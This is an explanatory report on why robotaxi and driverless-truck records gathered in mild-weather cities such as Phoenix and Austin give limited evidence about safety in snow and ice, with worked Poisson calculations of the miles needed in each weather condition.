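# Why testing autonomous vehicles in mild-weather sites gives limited evidence about safety in harder conditions

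## Where self-driving cars have been tested, and the terms needed to judge the record

A self-driving vehicle is one that a computer drives with no person supervising. Companies in the United States have done most of their driverless driving in cities with almost no snow or ice, such as Phoenix, Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Waymo, a robotaxi company and subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, has by far the largest record there, and the record is good. On its Safety Impact data page, Waymo reports 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix through June 2026, compared with 1.95 for human drivers in the same areas. In Austin, the rates are 0.52 for Waymo and 3.25 for human drivers.

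Suppose someone now has to decide whether the same cars may carry passengers in Minneapolis in January, when snow hides lane markings, ice lengthens braking distances and ploughed banks narrow the streets. A low crash rate in Phoenix is some evidence that the cars drive well in general. How much of that evidence applies to Minneapolis in winter depends on the weather in which the cars drove their Phoenix miles and on how their failures change with the weather.

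"Mild" here means only that a place gets little snow and ice. Phoenix counts as mild despite its dust storms, flash floods and extreme heat, and so does San Francisco despite its fog.

### The terms

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving, within stated limits, without needing a human to supervise. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Driverless trucks and robotaxis are Level 4, which means the system can operate without human intervention inside a specific domain, according to *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US* in Transport Topics.

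Driver assistance is a different product from an ADS. A system such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised) steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road and be ready to take control at all times, as Smart Cities Dive noted in a 2025 article on robotaxis and winter. When a Tesla owner drives through a snowstorm with the system on, the result reflects both the system and the driver, so those miles cannot substitute for ADS miles in snow.

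An automated driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, places, speeds, times and weather conditions the company designed it for. In 2019 and 2020, Waymo's driverless cars operated only in the eastern part of the Phoenix area, on roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less. They ran day and night, but not in heavy rain or dust storms. Readers need to know the ODD to interpret a crash record, because a fleet that stays parked during a storm adds no miles or crashes to the record.

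Driverless miles, which Waymo calls rider-only miles, are those with no human driver in the vehicle. Supervised test miles are miles that the ADS drives with a trained person at the wheel who can take over. Nearly all early testing was supervised. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reported 6.1 million supervised test miles in Phoenix during 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles there between January 2019 and September 2020, or about 94 supervised miles for every driverless mile.

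Supervised miles are harder to interpret because an operator who takes over in time also prevents the crash that would have exposed a fault. Waymo's researchers used simulations to estimate what would have happened without each takeover. They loaded the car's position, speed and sensor recordings into a simulation and ran the same version of the driving software for a few seconds. If the simulated car's path overlapped with another road user's, they modelled how that person would have braked or swerved. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts, and the cars had 18 real contacts during testing. Schwall and colleagues describe such simulations as informative but not definitive. Simulating takeovers on ice would also require new assumptions, including how hard the other car can brake.

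A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear, aviation, rail and medical device industries have long used the method. Aurora, which builds an ADS for long-distance trucks, describes its safety case in its *Driverless Safety Report 2025*. The case starts from the claim that the trucks are acceptably safe on public roads, splits that claim into sub-claims, and attaches evidence to each. Aurora writes a separate case for each use. When an operator is in the cab, part of the argument concerns that person's hiring and training. When there is no operator, those claims no longer apply, and Aurora has to support other claims about the ADS alone.

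A change of weather should have the same effect. If the stated use includes icy streets, the safety case needs a claim about ice and evidence for that claim, however strong the evidence from dry roads is. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and its crash record to check that judgement afterwards. In a city where the cars have never run, there is no crash record yet, so the decision has to rest on miles driven elsewhere and on other kinds of test.

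### The driverless miles, city by city

By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 34.0% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 30.4% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 24.7% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 7.8% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 3.2% |
| Total | 271.3 | 100% |

California accounts for 55% of these miles and Phoenix for another third. The miles from the five areas add up to the total, so the total excludes any miles Waymo drove in its newer cities. Those cities already included Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, where Waymo had to pause service in May 2026 because of flooded streets, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*.

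Waymo acknowledges that the cities where it operates have no appreciable snowfall, and that neither its own data nor the human crash data it uses for comparison include such weather. Another hundred million miles in Phoenix would make the safety estimate for Phoenix more precise without providing evidence about driving in snow.

In one of Waymo's best results, its cars drove these miles without a single-vehicle crash in which an airbag went off, where human drivers would have had about 54. Single-vehicle crashes include sliding off the road and hitting a pole, which ice makes more likely, but the cars drove on streets where the tyres nearly always had grip.

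Waymo publishes its miles by city and by small map cell, but not by weather, so outsiders cannot tell from these figures how many of the Bay Area's 82.4 million miles were driven in foggy or wet conditions.

### Why testing gathered in Arizona and Texas

Companies chose these places partly for their clear skies, not to represent American weather. In its *Capability spotlight* (2023), Aurora described Texas storms as typically short and intense, and said that it worked with customers to schedule its hauls for clear conditions. Scheduling around the weather is ordinary practice in freight, and it also gives engineers who are still working on merging or lane changes more days to test without the added difficulty of bad weather.

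Road layout helped as well, since much of the Phoenix area has wide, straight roads on a regular grid. Boston's chief of streets, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, told the city council in 2025 that many of Boston's streets are narrow and do not follow a typical grid, and that the city has some of the country's highest rates of walking and cycling. A robotaxi company that moves from Phoenix to Boston therefore faces different streets and different weather at once, and an assessor has to allow for both. This is less of a problem for trucks. In its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora bases its plans for fast expansion on the similarity of American interstate highways.

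State rules also affected where companies tested. In 2015, Arizona's governor issued an executive order inviting companies to test there. Texas forbids its cities to regulate autonomous vehicles, and the state did not require a permit until 28 May 2026, according to Axios' *Texas Testbed*. New York State, by contrast, did not allow Waymo to operate without a driver when the company started testing there in 2025, and California restricted autonomous trucks until 2026.

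The mileage table partly reflects demand, because a robotaxi service with customers drives where they want to go. Waymo says this largely explains its mix of driving. By early 2020 it was already giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in the Phoenix area, 5% to 10% of them driverless, and a company has good reason to keep adding cars where people already use them.

Freight demand helps explain where self-driving trucks are tested. The road from Dallas to Laredo leads to the country's largest international trade gateway. Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles, further than a human driver may legally go without a long rest, so a driverless truck can cut the transit time nearly in half. In the oilfields of West Texas, Aurora plans to haul sand for more than 20 hours a day over a 60-mile route. Competitors are pursuing similar loads. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* reported in October 2026 that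 Volvo and the developer Waabi were testing between Dallas and Houston, and that Kodiak, another developer, planned driverless runs on the same route for IKEA by the end of the year.

### The weather limits on driverless trucks in Texas

Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in April 2025, under tight limits. The trucks ran only in daylight until night runs began three months later, as Dallas Innovates reported in *Aurora Begins Nighttime Driverless Truck Runs Between Dallas and Houston*. They could drive in sustained winds of up to 25 mph and gusts of up to 35 mph. Aurora planned to add driving in rain later that year. It classed icy roads as "known-unsafe", meaning its engineers knew the ADS could not handle them, so it kept the trucks off the road when there was ice.

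Aurora then widened the limits in stages. The route from Fort Worth to El Paso crosses country with dust storms, so Aurora had to validate the trucks in dust before opening it. According to Aurora's *3Q25 Shareholder Letter*, its combination of sensors has twice the range of cameras in dense dust. Rain and heavy wind took longer, and Trucking Dive reported that the software release for them had slipped to January 2026. In February Aurora (2026) announced that the trucks could now drive themselves in rain, fog and heavy wind. It also disclosed that, under the earlier limits, bad weather of all kinds had constrained its driverless operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time in 2025.

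Aurora counted just over 250,000 driverless miles for its trucks by January 2026 and 370,000 by April, with no collision that it attributed to its own system. About two-thirds of the April total dates from before the trucks had clearance for rain, fog or heavy wind, so the safety record mostly covers Texas highways in better weather.

In May 2026, Aurora had still not validated its trucks for "more severe rain" and planned to do so in its next software release, according to its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). Neither that letter nor the February announcement includes snow or ice among the weather that the trucks can handle. By May, Aurora had also started supervised runs to Oklahoma City, where ice storms are a familiar winter hazard. It expects to expand its fleet to 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of 2026, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless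 truck production*.

### The reply that these places are not easy

Developers object to having their test sites called easy. In a blog post about weather, Waymo pointed out that Arizona has severe flash floods, extreme heat and haboobs (intense desert dust storms). It added that it had tested in 25 cities, including snowy Novi in Michigan, rainy Miami and foggy San Francisco. Its spokesperson Ethan Teicher told Smart Cities Dive that the company's five cities in 2025 already exposed it to heavy rain, thick fog, bright sun, and dust and ice storms. Trucking Dive noted in 2021 that northern Arizona has snow and ice, but Waymo's driverless miles in the state come from the desert around Phoenix.

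A city's bad weather adds to the driving record only if the cars drive in it. Aurora's 40% does indicate how often Texas weather is bad enough to interfere with a truck, and the Bay Area miles may well contain useful evidence about fog. But Waymo's driverless cars stayed off Phoenix roads in heavy rain and dust storms in 2019 and 2020, and the company still pauses service when conditions get bad enough. In November 2026 several of its cars stalled during heavy rain in San Francisco, and it halted service for a day. It stopped again the following Monday, ahead of forecast storms and coastal flooding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). It had already tightened its weather limits in May, when it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some drove into flooded roads in Texas.

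Pausing is right when the cars cannot cope with the weather, but it removes from the record the hours that would have tested them hardest. The recorded miles therefore come from better weather, on average, than the city had.

In 2025 David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, said that the company had not yet validated its system for fully driverless operation in falling snow or with snow on the ground.

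### Where the service has spread since

Waymo now operates well beyond the five areas in the table, in markets that include Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Denver (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Kelety also reports that Waymo stopped all freeway rides in November 2026, after cars drove into a construction zone and California barred them from its freeways. For now, new passenger miles come from city streets.

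Denver is the important addition for evidence about winter driving. Waymo began driverless rides there on 1 September 2026, with dozens of cars covering 60 square miles (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). Denver was its 14th city, and it plans to add 20 more. Riders there get a new model, the Ojai, which has lidar, radar, 13 cameras and improved sensor cleaning for snow. Waymo had announced a winter-driving programme in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), and it was still testing in snow in late November 2026.

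Teicher said in 2025 that Waymo would pause operations whenever snowfall exceeded what its technology could handle. If it does so during its first winter in Denver, the cars will add driverless miles on clear days and few or none in snow. Anyone relying on the total mileage for Denver would then greatly overestimate how much the cars had driven in snow.

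## Listing the weather conditions a safety claim must cover and counting the miles in each

An assessor who wants to know how many of a fleet's miles are relevant to a Minneapolis winter has to start with the company's safety claim, because its wording determines which miles count. The assessor then lists the conditions the claim covers and counts the miles in each.

### Writing a claim that can be tested

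To be testable, a safety claim must specify which cars, streets and weather it covers and how safe is safe enough. "Our cars are safe in winter" is too vague on all four. A company could instead claim that its current car, running software release 12 with nobody at the wheel, has fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers on the same Minneapolis city streets when snow is falling and visibility is above 1 km.

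The release number matters because Waymo judges readiness one software release at a time. The car model matters too, because a result from an older car may not hold for a new model such as the Ojai, which has improved sensor cleaning. The visibility limit excludes heavy snow, so Waymo would need separate evidence before driving in it.

The crash rate depends heavily on which outcome is counted. Across all its cities, Waymo reports 0.67 crashes per million miles in which anyone reported an injury and 0.29 in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. The rate falls to 0.05 for airbags in the Waymo car and to 0.01 for serious injuries and deaths. An assessor should choose the outcome before looking at the data, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards. For winter driving, it makes sense to add an outcome that these rates leave out, such as a car getting stuck in snow and blocking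 an ambulance.

The crash rates being compared also need to use the same unit. In the United States in 2022, police reported about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

### How the standards divide weather, road surface and light

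Starting from an existing taxonomy of driving conditions makes it harder to overlook the awkward ones. ISO 34503, the current international standard for describing an ODD, distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the conditions that the vehicle can expect where it will operate (International Organization for Standardization, 2023). The target domain can include weather that the ODD does not.

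ISO requires a comparison of the test scenarios with the ODD to see how much of it the tests cover. A company whose ODD excludes snow could do perfectly on that comparison without testing in snow, even though its cars in Minneapolis would still encounter it. It is safer to list the city's weather conditions first and then mark which ones the ODD includes. For the excluded conditions, the company needs evidence that the car will detect the change and stop safely.

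ISO 34503 grew out of a British specification, PAS 1883. Khastgir's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020) divides an ODD into scenery (roads and junctions), environmental conditions (weather and light) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). The British Standards Institution has since turned the specification into a guide to applying the ISO standard, *Operational design domain* (2025), but the 2020 version is still a convenient example because it has numerical bands.

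| Feature | Classes in PAS 1883 (2020) |
| --- | --- |
| Rain | Light (under 2.5 mm an hour), moderate (2.5 to 7.6), heavy (7.6 to 50), violent (50 to 100), cloudburst (over 100) |
| Falling snow | Light (visibility above 1 km), moderate (0.5 to 1 km), heavy (under 0.5 km) |
| Particles in the air | Mist and fog, sand and dust, smoke and pollution, volcanic ash, marine particles on coasts |
| Road surface | Wet, standing water, flooded, icy, snow-covered, contaminated (leaves, oil, mud), mirage |
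| Light | Day (above 2,000 lux), low light, night (below 1 lux), with cloud cover and artificial light as further features |

Khastgir classified falling snow as weather, but snow on the road as scenery, along with other road surfaces. This distinction is useful because the two often occur separately. Snow can melt as soon as it lands on a warm road, and a side street can stay covered in snow for a week of clear weather. A company that claims its cars can handle "snow" should specify whether it means falling snow, snow on the road or both.

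### Why "rain" and "snow" are too coarse

Even "snow on the road", a single class in PAS 1883, covers surfaces that cause different problems. Packed snow reduces grip and hides lane markings. Slush drags at the wheels and can freeze into ruts overnight. Black ice, which belongs to the icy class, leaves the markings visible and looks much like a wet road. Ploughed snowbanks narrow the lanes and can hide a child waiting to cross, even when the road between them is dry. A successful test on packed snow gives little evidence about black ice or snowbanks, so an assessor should list all three separately. Khastgir allows users to extend the taxonomy in this way.

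Freezing rain and hail are optional in PAS 1883, but anyone assessing a northern city should include them. Britain's Department for Transport lists both as cold-weather hazards, along with the ice that freezing fog leaves on surfaces. If that ice forms on a sensor cover, it may block part of the car's view while the road is still clear.

"Rain" is also too broad a category, since it covers both a drizzle of 1 mm an hour and a storm of 60 mm an hour. A storm can also leave standing water on the road for hours after it ends.

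One of Khastgir's own examples, from the Capri project's off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, shows how easily a description can lose detail. The trial's checklist permits snow and standing water at "small depths only", without giving a figure, while the prose description of the same ODD permits both with no depth limit. Someone who read only the prose could conclude that the vehicle can drive in deep snow.

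How a company measures weather also affects what an assessor can count later. According to Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021), a company can describe weather by its physical properties, such as droplet size, or by its effects, such as visibility. Physical properties relate more directly to what happens to the sensors, but historical records are more likely to include visibility. Khastgir adds that visibility is a measure of human sight, so it applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. A visibility of 300 metres in fog is therefore a better guide to what cameras can detect than to what radar can detect.

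### Measuring coverage

Testers can calculate coverage as the share of the listed conditions that their tests have included. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, divide the number of scenario classes that appear at least once in the recorded driving by the number of possible classes. A scenario class is one combination of features. Three independent yes-or-no features, such as whether the car is turning left, whether there is oncoming traffic and whether a pedestrian is crossing, make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. A test drive that includes only one class has a coverage of 12.5%.

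Many weather features have more than two values, so the number of combinations grows faster. Nine precipitation categories (none, five bands of rain and three of snow), six road surfaces (dry, wet, standing water, flooded, icy and snow-covered) and three levels of light (day, low light and night) make 9 × 6 × 3 = 162 combinations. Fog, present or absent, doubles the number to 324, and five types of intersection raise it to 1,620. The assessor should remove combinations that cannot last more than a moment, such as a cloudburst on a dry road, before calculating a percentage.

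Pairwise testing reduces the work by covering every pair of values at least once, such as heavy snow with ice, heavy snow with night, and ice with night, but not every combination of three. The 162 combinations above then need only 54 tests, one for each pairing of precipitation and surface, with the light level rotating between them. The other 108 combinations go untested, so pairwise testing can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as heavy snow, ice and night. Testing every combination of three would find it, but with only three features that means running all 162 tests. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) mentions this family of methods, known as t-wise sampling, as a way to approach full coverage with a limited number of tests.

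A coverage percentage depends heavily on which features the tester includes, so it means little without a list of them. Schallau and colleagues ran 100 five-minute simulations of city traffic, each with a random map, time of day and weather. They analysed each run from the viewpoint of every vehicle, which gave them 1,104 hours of driving. Coverage was 97% when they considered only the environment and traffic density. With their full set of features, coverage of the same driving was 26%, and 3,702 classes never appeared.

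The measure also counts a class as fully covered after one appearance. When Schallau and colleagues considered road layout and traffic together, they observed 175 classes, but 15 of these accounted for 75% of the driving segments. Many of the other 160 appeared in only a few segments.

Recording a weather condition during testing also doesn't show that the car handled it safely. Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter ratio, which divides the number of different tests the car has passed safely by the minimum number that the operational design domain (ODD) requires.

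An assessor should also check whether the measure of coverage includes weather. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) includes weather and lighting in its definition of coverage, but the 95 categories it uses to label real driving are types of conflict, such as a rear-end conflict or a loss of traction. A fleet could in principle record all 95 without ever driving in snow.

### Counting the miles in each condition

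Coverage counts a condition that occurs for an hour a year the same as one that lasts all winter, so the assessor also needs the exposure, meaning the number of miles driven in each condition.

The best source for the miles driven in each condition would be the company's own driving logs, matched to the weather at each time and place. Waymo's public data files list a report number for each crash, so a researcher could look up the weather at the time. But the files do not break down miles by weather or software release, so the researcher could not calculate a crash rate for rain or fog. Waymo (2023) has written that comparisons between autonomous vehicle systems should account for weather and hours of operation.

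Aurora's 40% figure for Texas measures how often bad weather restricted its trucks, not how many miles they drove in rain or fog.

Outsiders can roughly estimate the miles in each weather condition by multiplying the total miles by the share of hours in which the condition occurred. The table below gives these estimates for Waymo's 92.1 million driverless miles in Phoenix and for an imaginary fleet's planned 10 million miles in Minneapolis.

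| Condition | Phoenix, assumed share of hours | Phoenix, estimated miles | Minneapolis, assumed share of hours | Minneapolis, expected miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | 1.5% | 1,380,000 | 6% | 600,000 |
| Falling snow | 0% | 0 | 8% | 800,000 |
| Fog | 0.1% | 92,000 | 1% | 100,000 |
| Air below freezing | 0.1% | 92,000 | 35% | 3,500,000 |

The rows overlap, because snow usually falls in freezing air, so they should not be added together. The estimates rest on these assumptions:

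1. The shares of hours are round numbers chosen for illustration, not measurements. An assessor should replace them with counts from the hourly records of the two cities' airport weather stations.
2. The fleet drives the same number of miles in every hour of the year. In reality, a robotaxi service is busier at some times than others, and a growing fleet drives more miles towards the end of the period.
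3. The cars drive at the same speed in all weather. If they slow down in snow, they cover fewer miles in each snowy hour.
4. The whole service area has the same weather as the airport. Khastgir warns that rainfall can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, so this is a weak assumption for storms.
5. The fleet never stops because of the weather.

On these assumptions, the Phoenix record contains more than twice as many miles in rain as the Minneapolis fleet would drive, so it may include useful evidence about rain if the cars were on the road when it rained. It contains only 92,000 miles in freezing air, compared with 3.5 million for Minneapolis. It contains no miles in snow, and better climate data would hardly change that.

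The table is still too coarse for a decision about ice. Roads are dry during many freezing hours, so the number of icy miles in Minneapolis would be well below 3.5 million. But snow stays on the ground for much more than the 8% of hours in which it falls. To count miles by road surface, the assessor would need other records, such as road-sensor readings, ploughing logs or the cars' measurements of wheel slip.

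### What happens to the count when fleets stop in storms

Real fleets stop for bad weather, which can change the count more than any error in the climate data. Suppose the Minneapolis fleet pauses for three-quarters of the hours in which snow falls. Its snow miles drop from 800,000 to 200,000, and its total from 10 million to 9.4 million. Snow then accounts for 2.1% of the recorded miles, although it falls in 8% of the hours.

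The remaining 200,000 miles also come from the lightest snow, because the company is unwilling to run its cars in anything heavier. Suppose the cars would have one crash per million miles in light snow and ten per million in heavier snow. The record would reflect only the light-snow rate. If the fleet had driven through all the snow, three-quarters of its miles would have been in heavier snow, and its overall rate would have been 7.75 crashes per million miles.

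The company can reasonably leave out miles in heavy snow if it pauses service in those conditions and claims only that the service is safe with those pauses. It must then show that the pauses work, including for cars already carrying passengers when the snow gets heavier. If the company later wants to operate in heavier snow, its record from the paused service will provide almost no evidence about whether that is safe.

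For each weather condition, an assessor should ask how many hours it occurred, how many of those hours the fleet ran, and how many miles the fleet drove in that time. The assessor should count driverless miles and supervised test miles separately.

### Repeated trips and old software

A hundred cars in the same snowfall record about a hundred times as many miles as one car, but they all meet similar snow, at similar temperatures, on streets ploughed by the same crews. If that snowfall happens to be an easy one, all hundred cars will look safe. The same effect occurs in simulations by Schallau and colleagues. They obtained 1,104 hours of driving by viewing little more than eight hours of simulated time from about 130 vehicles on average, and they set the weather at random only 100 times. An assessor should record the number of separate storms as well as the number of miles.

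Repeating the same streets has a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues point out that the value of each test mile falls quickly when most miles are on quiet highways the cars have already driven many times. Cho and Behl (2020) argue in *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* that a car that drives the same highway a million times encounters fewer kinds of situations than one that drives 500,000 miles in a crowded city. Repeated trips have some value because traffic changes from day to day and a rare fault may appear only on the thousandth trip, but they cannot replace trips on streets with different slopes, widths and snow ploughing.

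Software updates also weaken older evidence. An update that improves how the car detects pedestrians in falling snow might also make it brake for harmless clouds of exhaust on a cold morning. Zhao and colleagues call it an open question whether every update, major or minor, requires repeating the tests. Until a company shows that an update has not made winter driving worse, the assessor should list the miles from each release separately and give less weight to those from older releases.

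In the Minneapolis example, suppose the fleet drove half of its 200,000 snow miles before a major update. The current release then has 100,000 miles in falling snow, all of it light and perhaps from only ten snowfalls. The company can still truthfully announce that it has driven 9.4 million miles in Minneapolis.

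## Calculating what the miles in one condition can show

A fleet that has driven 50,000 miles in falling snow without an injury crash has an observed injury crash rate of zero, but its true rate could still be higher. An assessor needs the upper limit, which is the highest crash rate still compatible with the record at a stated confidence, usually 95%. This limit is high after a short distance, even if there were no crashes.

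### The upper limit after a crash-free record

Statisticians usually model rare crashes with the Poisson distribution. It gives the probability of each possible number of events when they happen independently and at a constant average rate. If a fleet averages λ crashes per mile and drives n miles, its expected number of crashes is λn, and the probability of exactly k crashes is:

P(k) = (λn)^k × e^(−λn) ÷ k!

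For zero crashes this reduces to e^(−λn). To find the 95% upper limit, the assessor sets that probability to 5% and solves for the rate:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n = 2.996 ÷ n, or about 3 ÷ n

For 50,000 crash-free snow miles, the limit is 3 ÷ 50,000, or 60 injury crashes per million miles. That is about 16 times Waymo's human benchmark, which averages 3.77 injury crashes per million miles across its five areas.

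A high limit does not mean that the cars are dangerous. Cars that crashed in snow at the benchmark rate would average 0.19 crashes in 50,000 miles and have an 83% chance of no crashes. But cars that crashed at ten times that rate would still have a 15% chance of no crashes, so the assessor cannot rule out a rate that high.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record with no failures would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*). It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the true rate is below the limit.

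A fleet needs about 795,000 crash-free snow miles to bring the limit for snow down to 3.77 per million miles. The imaginary Minneapolis fleet would drive 800,000 if it never paused, which is just enough. If it paused for three-quarters of the snowy hours, it would drive only 200,000, and the limit would be 15 per million miles. A fleet would need 14.3 million crash-free snow miles to bring the limit down to 0.21 per million miles, the benchmark for crashes that cause a serious injury or death. Both benchmarks come from cities without snow, so they are only stand-ins for a human crash rate in snow.

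The 3 in the formula rises to 4.7 for one crash, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. A good fleet can fail a test that allows no crashes. Cars with a true rate of 0.67 crashes per million miles in snow, as low as Waymo's current average, would have a 41% chance of at least one crash in 795,000 miles. If the assessor allowed one crash in 1.26 million miles, the same cars would have a 79% chance of passing.

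The company has to choose its test before it starts. Suppose it instead checks whether it has had no crashes by 795,000 miles, continues to 1.26 million (allowing one crash) if it fails, and continues to 1.67 million (allowing two) if it fails again. Cars exactly as dangerous as the benchmark would pass one of those three checks 9.4% of the time, rather than the 5% for a single check. More checks would raise the chance of passing by luck further.

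### The RAND study

The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study of how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they were as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

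That is the distance needed to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are better takes many more miles, because the assessor must distinguish two similar rates and the cars will have some crashes. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than human drivers', 5 billion miles would give only a 50% chance of demonstrating the improvement at 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an 80% chance would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the same 100 cars. Demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

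| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed to match it | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement (80% chance of success) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The injury rate here counts injured people nationwide, while Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 counts crashed vehicles on city streets, so the two are not interchangeable.

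Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. That seemed obvious in 2016, when Google's fleet of 55 cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in seven years. Waymo has since driven 271.3 million driverless miles, close to RAND's 275 million, with about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death. Mileage has therefore turned out to be practical evidence about injury crashes in mild weather, although Waymo gathered most of it after putting the cars into service.

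The cars have driven almost no miles in snow so far. Suppose their true injury-crash rate in snow is 20% below 3.77 per million miles. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, they would need about 33 million snow miles for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 3.77. A fleet with 8% of its miles in snow would have to drive about 410 million miles in total.

Some safety researchers object that the RAND method ignores everything about a car except its mileage. A contributor to a system safety mailing list argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that any developer would take many precautions that give some confidence in a vehicle before it reaches the road, but conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove. Zhao, Robu and colleagues found that counting such earlier evidence could cut the 275 million miles to 69 million if the evidence was strong, or raise it to 476 million if it was weak.

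### The overall rate in a new city

A safety claim often covers a whole year of service rather than snow alone. The overall crash rate is then the sum, over all conditions, of each condition's share of the miles multiplied by its crash rate:

overall rate = (share₁ × rate₁) + (share₂ × rate₂) + …

The conditions must not overlap, and their shares must add up to 100%. Suppose the cars in Minneapolis will drive 8% of their miles in falling snow and 92% in other weather. Suppose also that their rate in other weather is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the same as Waymo's average across its present cities. With 50,000 crash-free snow miles, the upper limit for the year is:

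(0.92 × 0.67) + (0.08 × 60) = 0.62 + 4.80 = 5.42 per million miles

The limit is above the human benchmark of 3.77, despite 271 million miles of mild-weather driving. Almost 90% of the limit comes from the snow term, and more miles in Phoenix would not change that term.

The fleet needs only about 26,000 more crash-free snow miles to bring the overall limit down to 3.77. The limit for snow has to fall to (3.77 − 0.62) ÷ 0.08, or 39.4 per million, which takes about 76,000 such miles in total. For serious-injury crashes, the mild-weather rate is 0.01 and the benchmark is 0.21, so the limit for snow has to fall to 2.5 per million, which takes about 1.2 million snow miles.

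| Crash-free snow miles | Upper limit in snow | Overall limit, injury crashes (benchmark 3.77) | Overall limit, serious-injury crashes (benchmark 0.21) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 60 | 5.42 | 4.81 |
| 76,000 | 39.4 | 3.77 | 3.16 |
| 200,000 | 15 | 1.81 | 1.21 |
| 800,000 | 3.7 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| 1,200,000 | 2.5 | 0.82 | 0.21 |

All rates in the table are crashes per million miles.

The fleet reaches the benchmark much sooner for injury crashes because the upper limit on the crash rate, when no crashes have occurred, depends only on distance. After 50,000 crash-free miles, the limit is 60 per million miles for both injury crashes and serious-injury crashes. Human drivers have 18 times as many injury crashes as serious-injury crashes, so the limit must fall much further to get below the serious-injury benchmark.

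An assessor could reduce the miles needed by using the injury record in place of the serious-injury record, but only by assuming that the same fraction of crashes is serious in snow as in mild weather. That fraction could easily change, because lower speeds would make crashes milder and a slide into oncoming traffic would make them worse.

An overall limit below the benchmark can also hide a serious problem in snow. With 76,000 snow miles, the fleet would pass the test for the year, yet its record would still be compatible with 39 injury crashes per million snow miles, ten times the benchmark. Someone who rides only when it snows gets little benefit from the cars' good record in July, so the assessor should report the limit for snow alongside the overall one.

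### Rare conditions with very few test miles

A rare condition can account for most of the overall limit if the cars have hardly driven in it. Suppose that 1% of the Minneapolis miles will be in freezing rain, and the fleet has driven 2,000 miles (0.002 million) in it without a crash. Freezing rain alone then adds 0.01 × 3 ÷ 0.002, or 15 crashes per million miles, to the overall limit, three times as much as snow.

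When two or more conditions have crash-free records, adding their limits together is too pessimistic because it assumes that the cars were lucky in every condition at once. If the expected number of crashes across all these miles had been more than three, the chance of seeing none would have been below 5%. The worst case still compatible with the record therefore has three expected crashes in total, all in the condition with the highest ratio of service share to test miles. Here that condition is freezing rain, so the combined limit from snow and freezing rain is 15 per million, not 19.8.

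The next test mile is therefore most useful in the condition with the highest ratio. If the test miles have the same mix of conditions as the service, all the ratios are equal, and the overall limit is again 3 divided by the total miles. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) makes that assumption in its Poisson model, which treats testing as uniform across the ODD, and warns that tests that favour some scenarios over others can lead to incorrect conclusions.

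### The assumptions behind these limits

The Poisson formula treats each mile as an independent trial with the same crash rate, but miles driven in the same snowfall share similar conditions. Suppose one snowfall in ten leaves a layer of ice under the snow, and the cars crash only on that ice. A fleet that has driven in ten snowfalls has a 35% chance of having missed the icy kind, whether it drove 5,000 miles or 500,000. By the same reasoning as before, up to 26% of snowfalls could be dangerous even if the fleet drove through ten without a crash. An upper limit on the crash rate based only on miles is too low when those miles come from a few storms.

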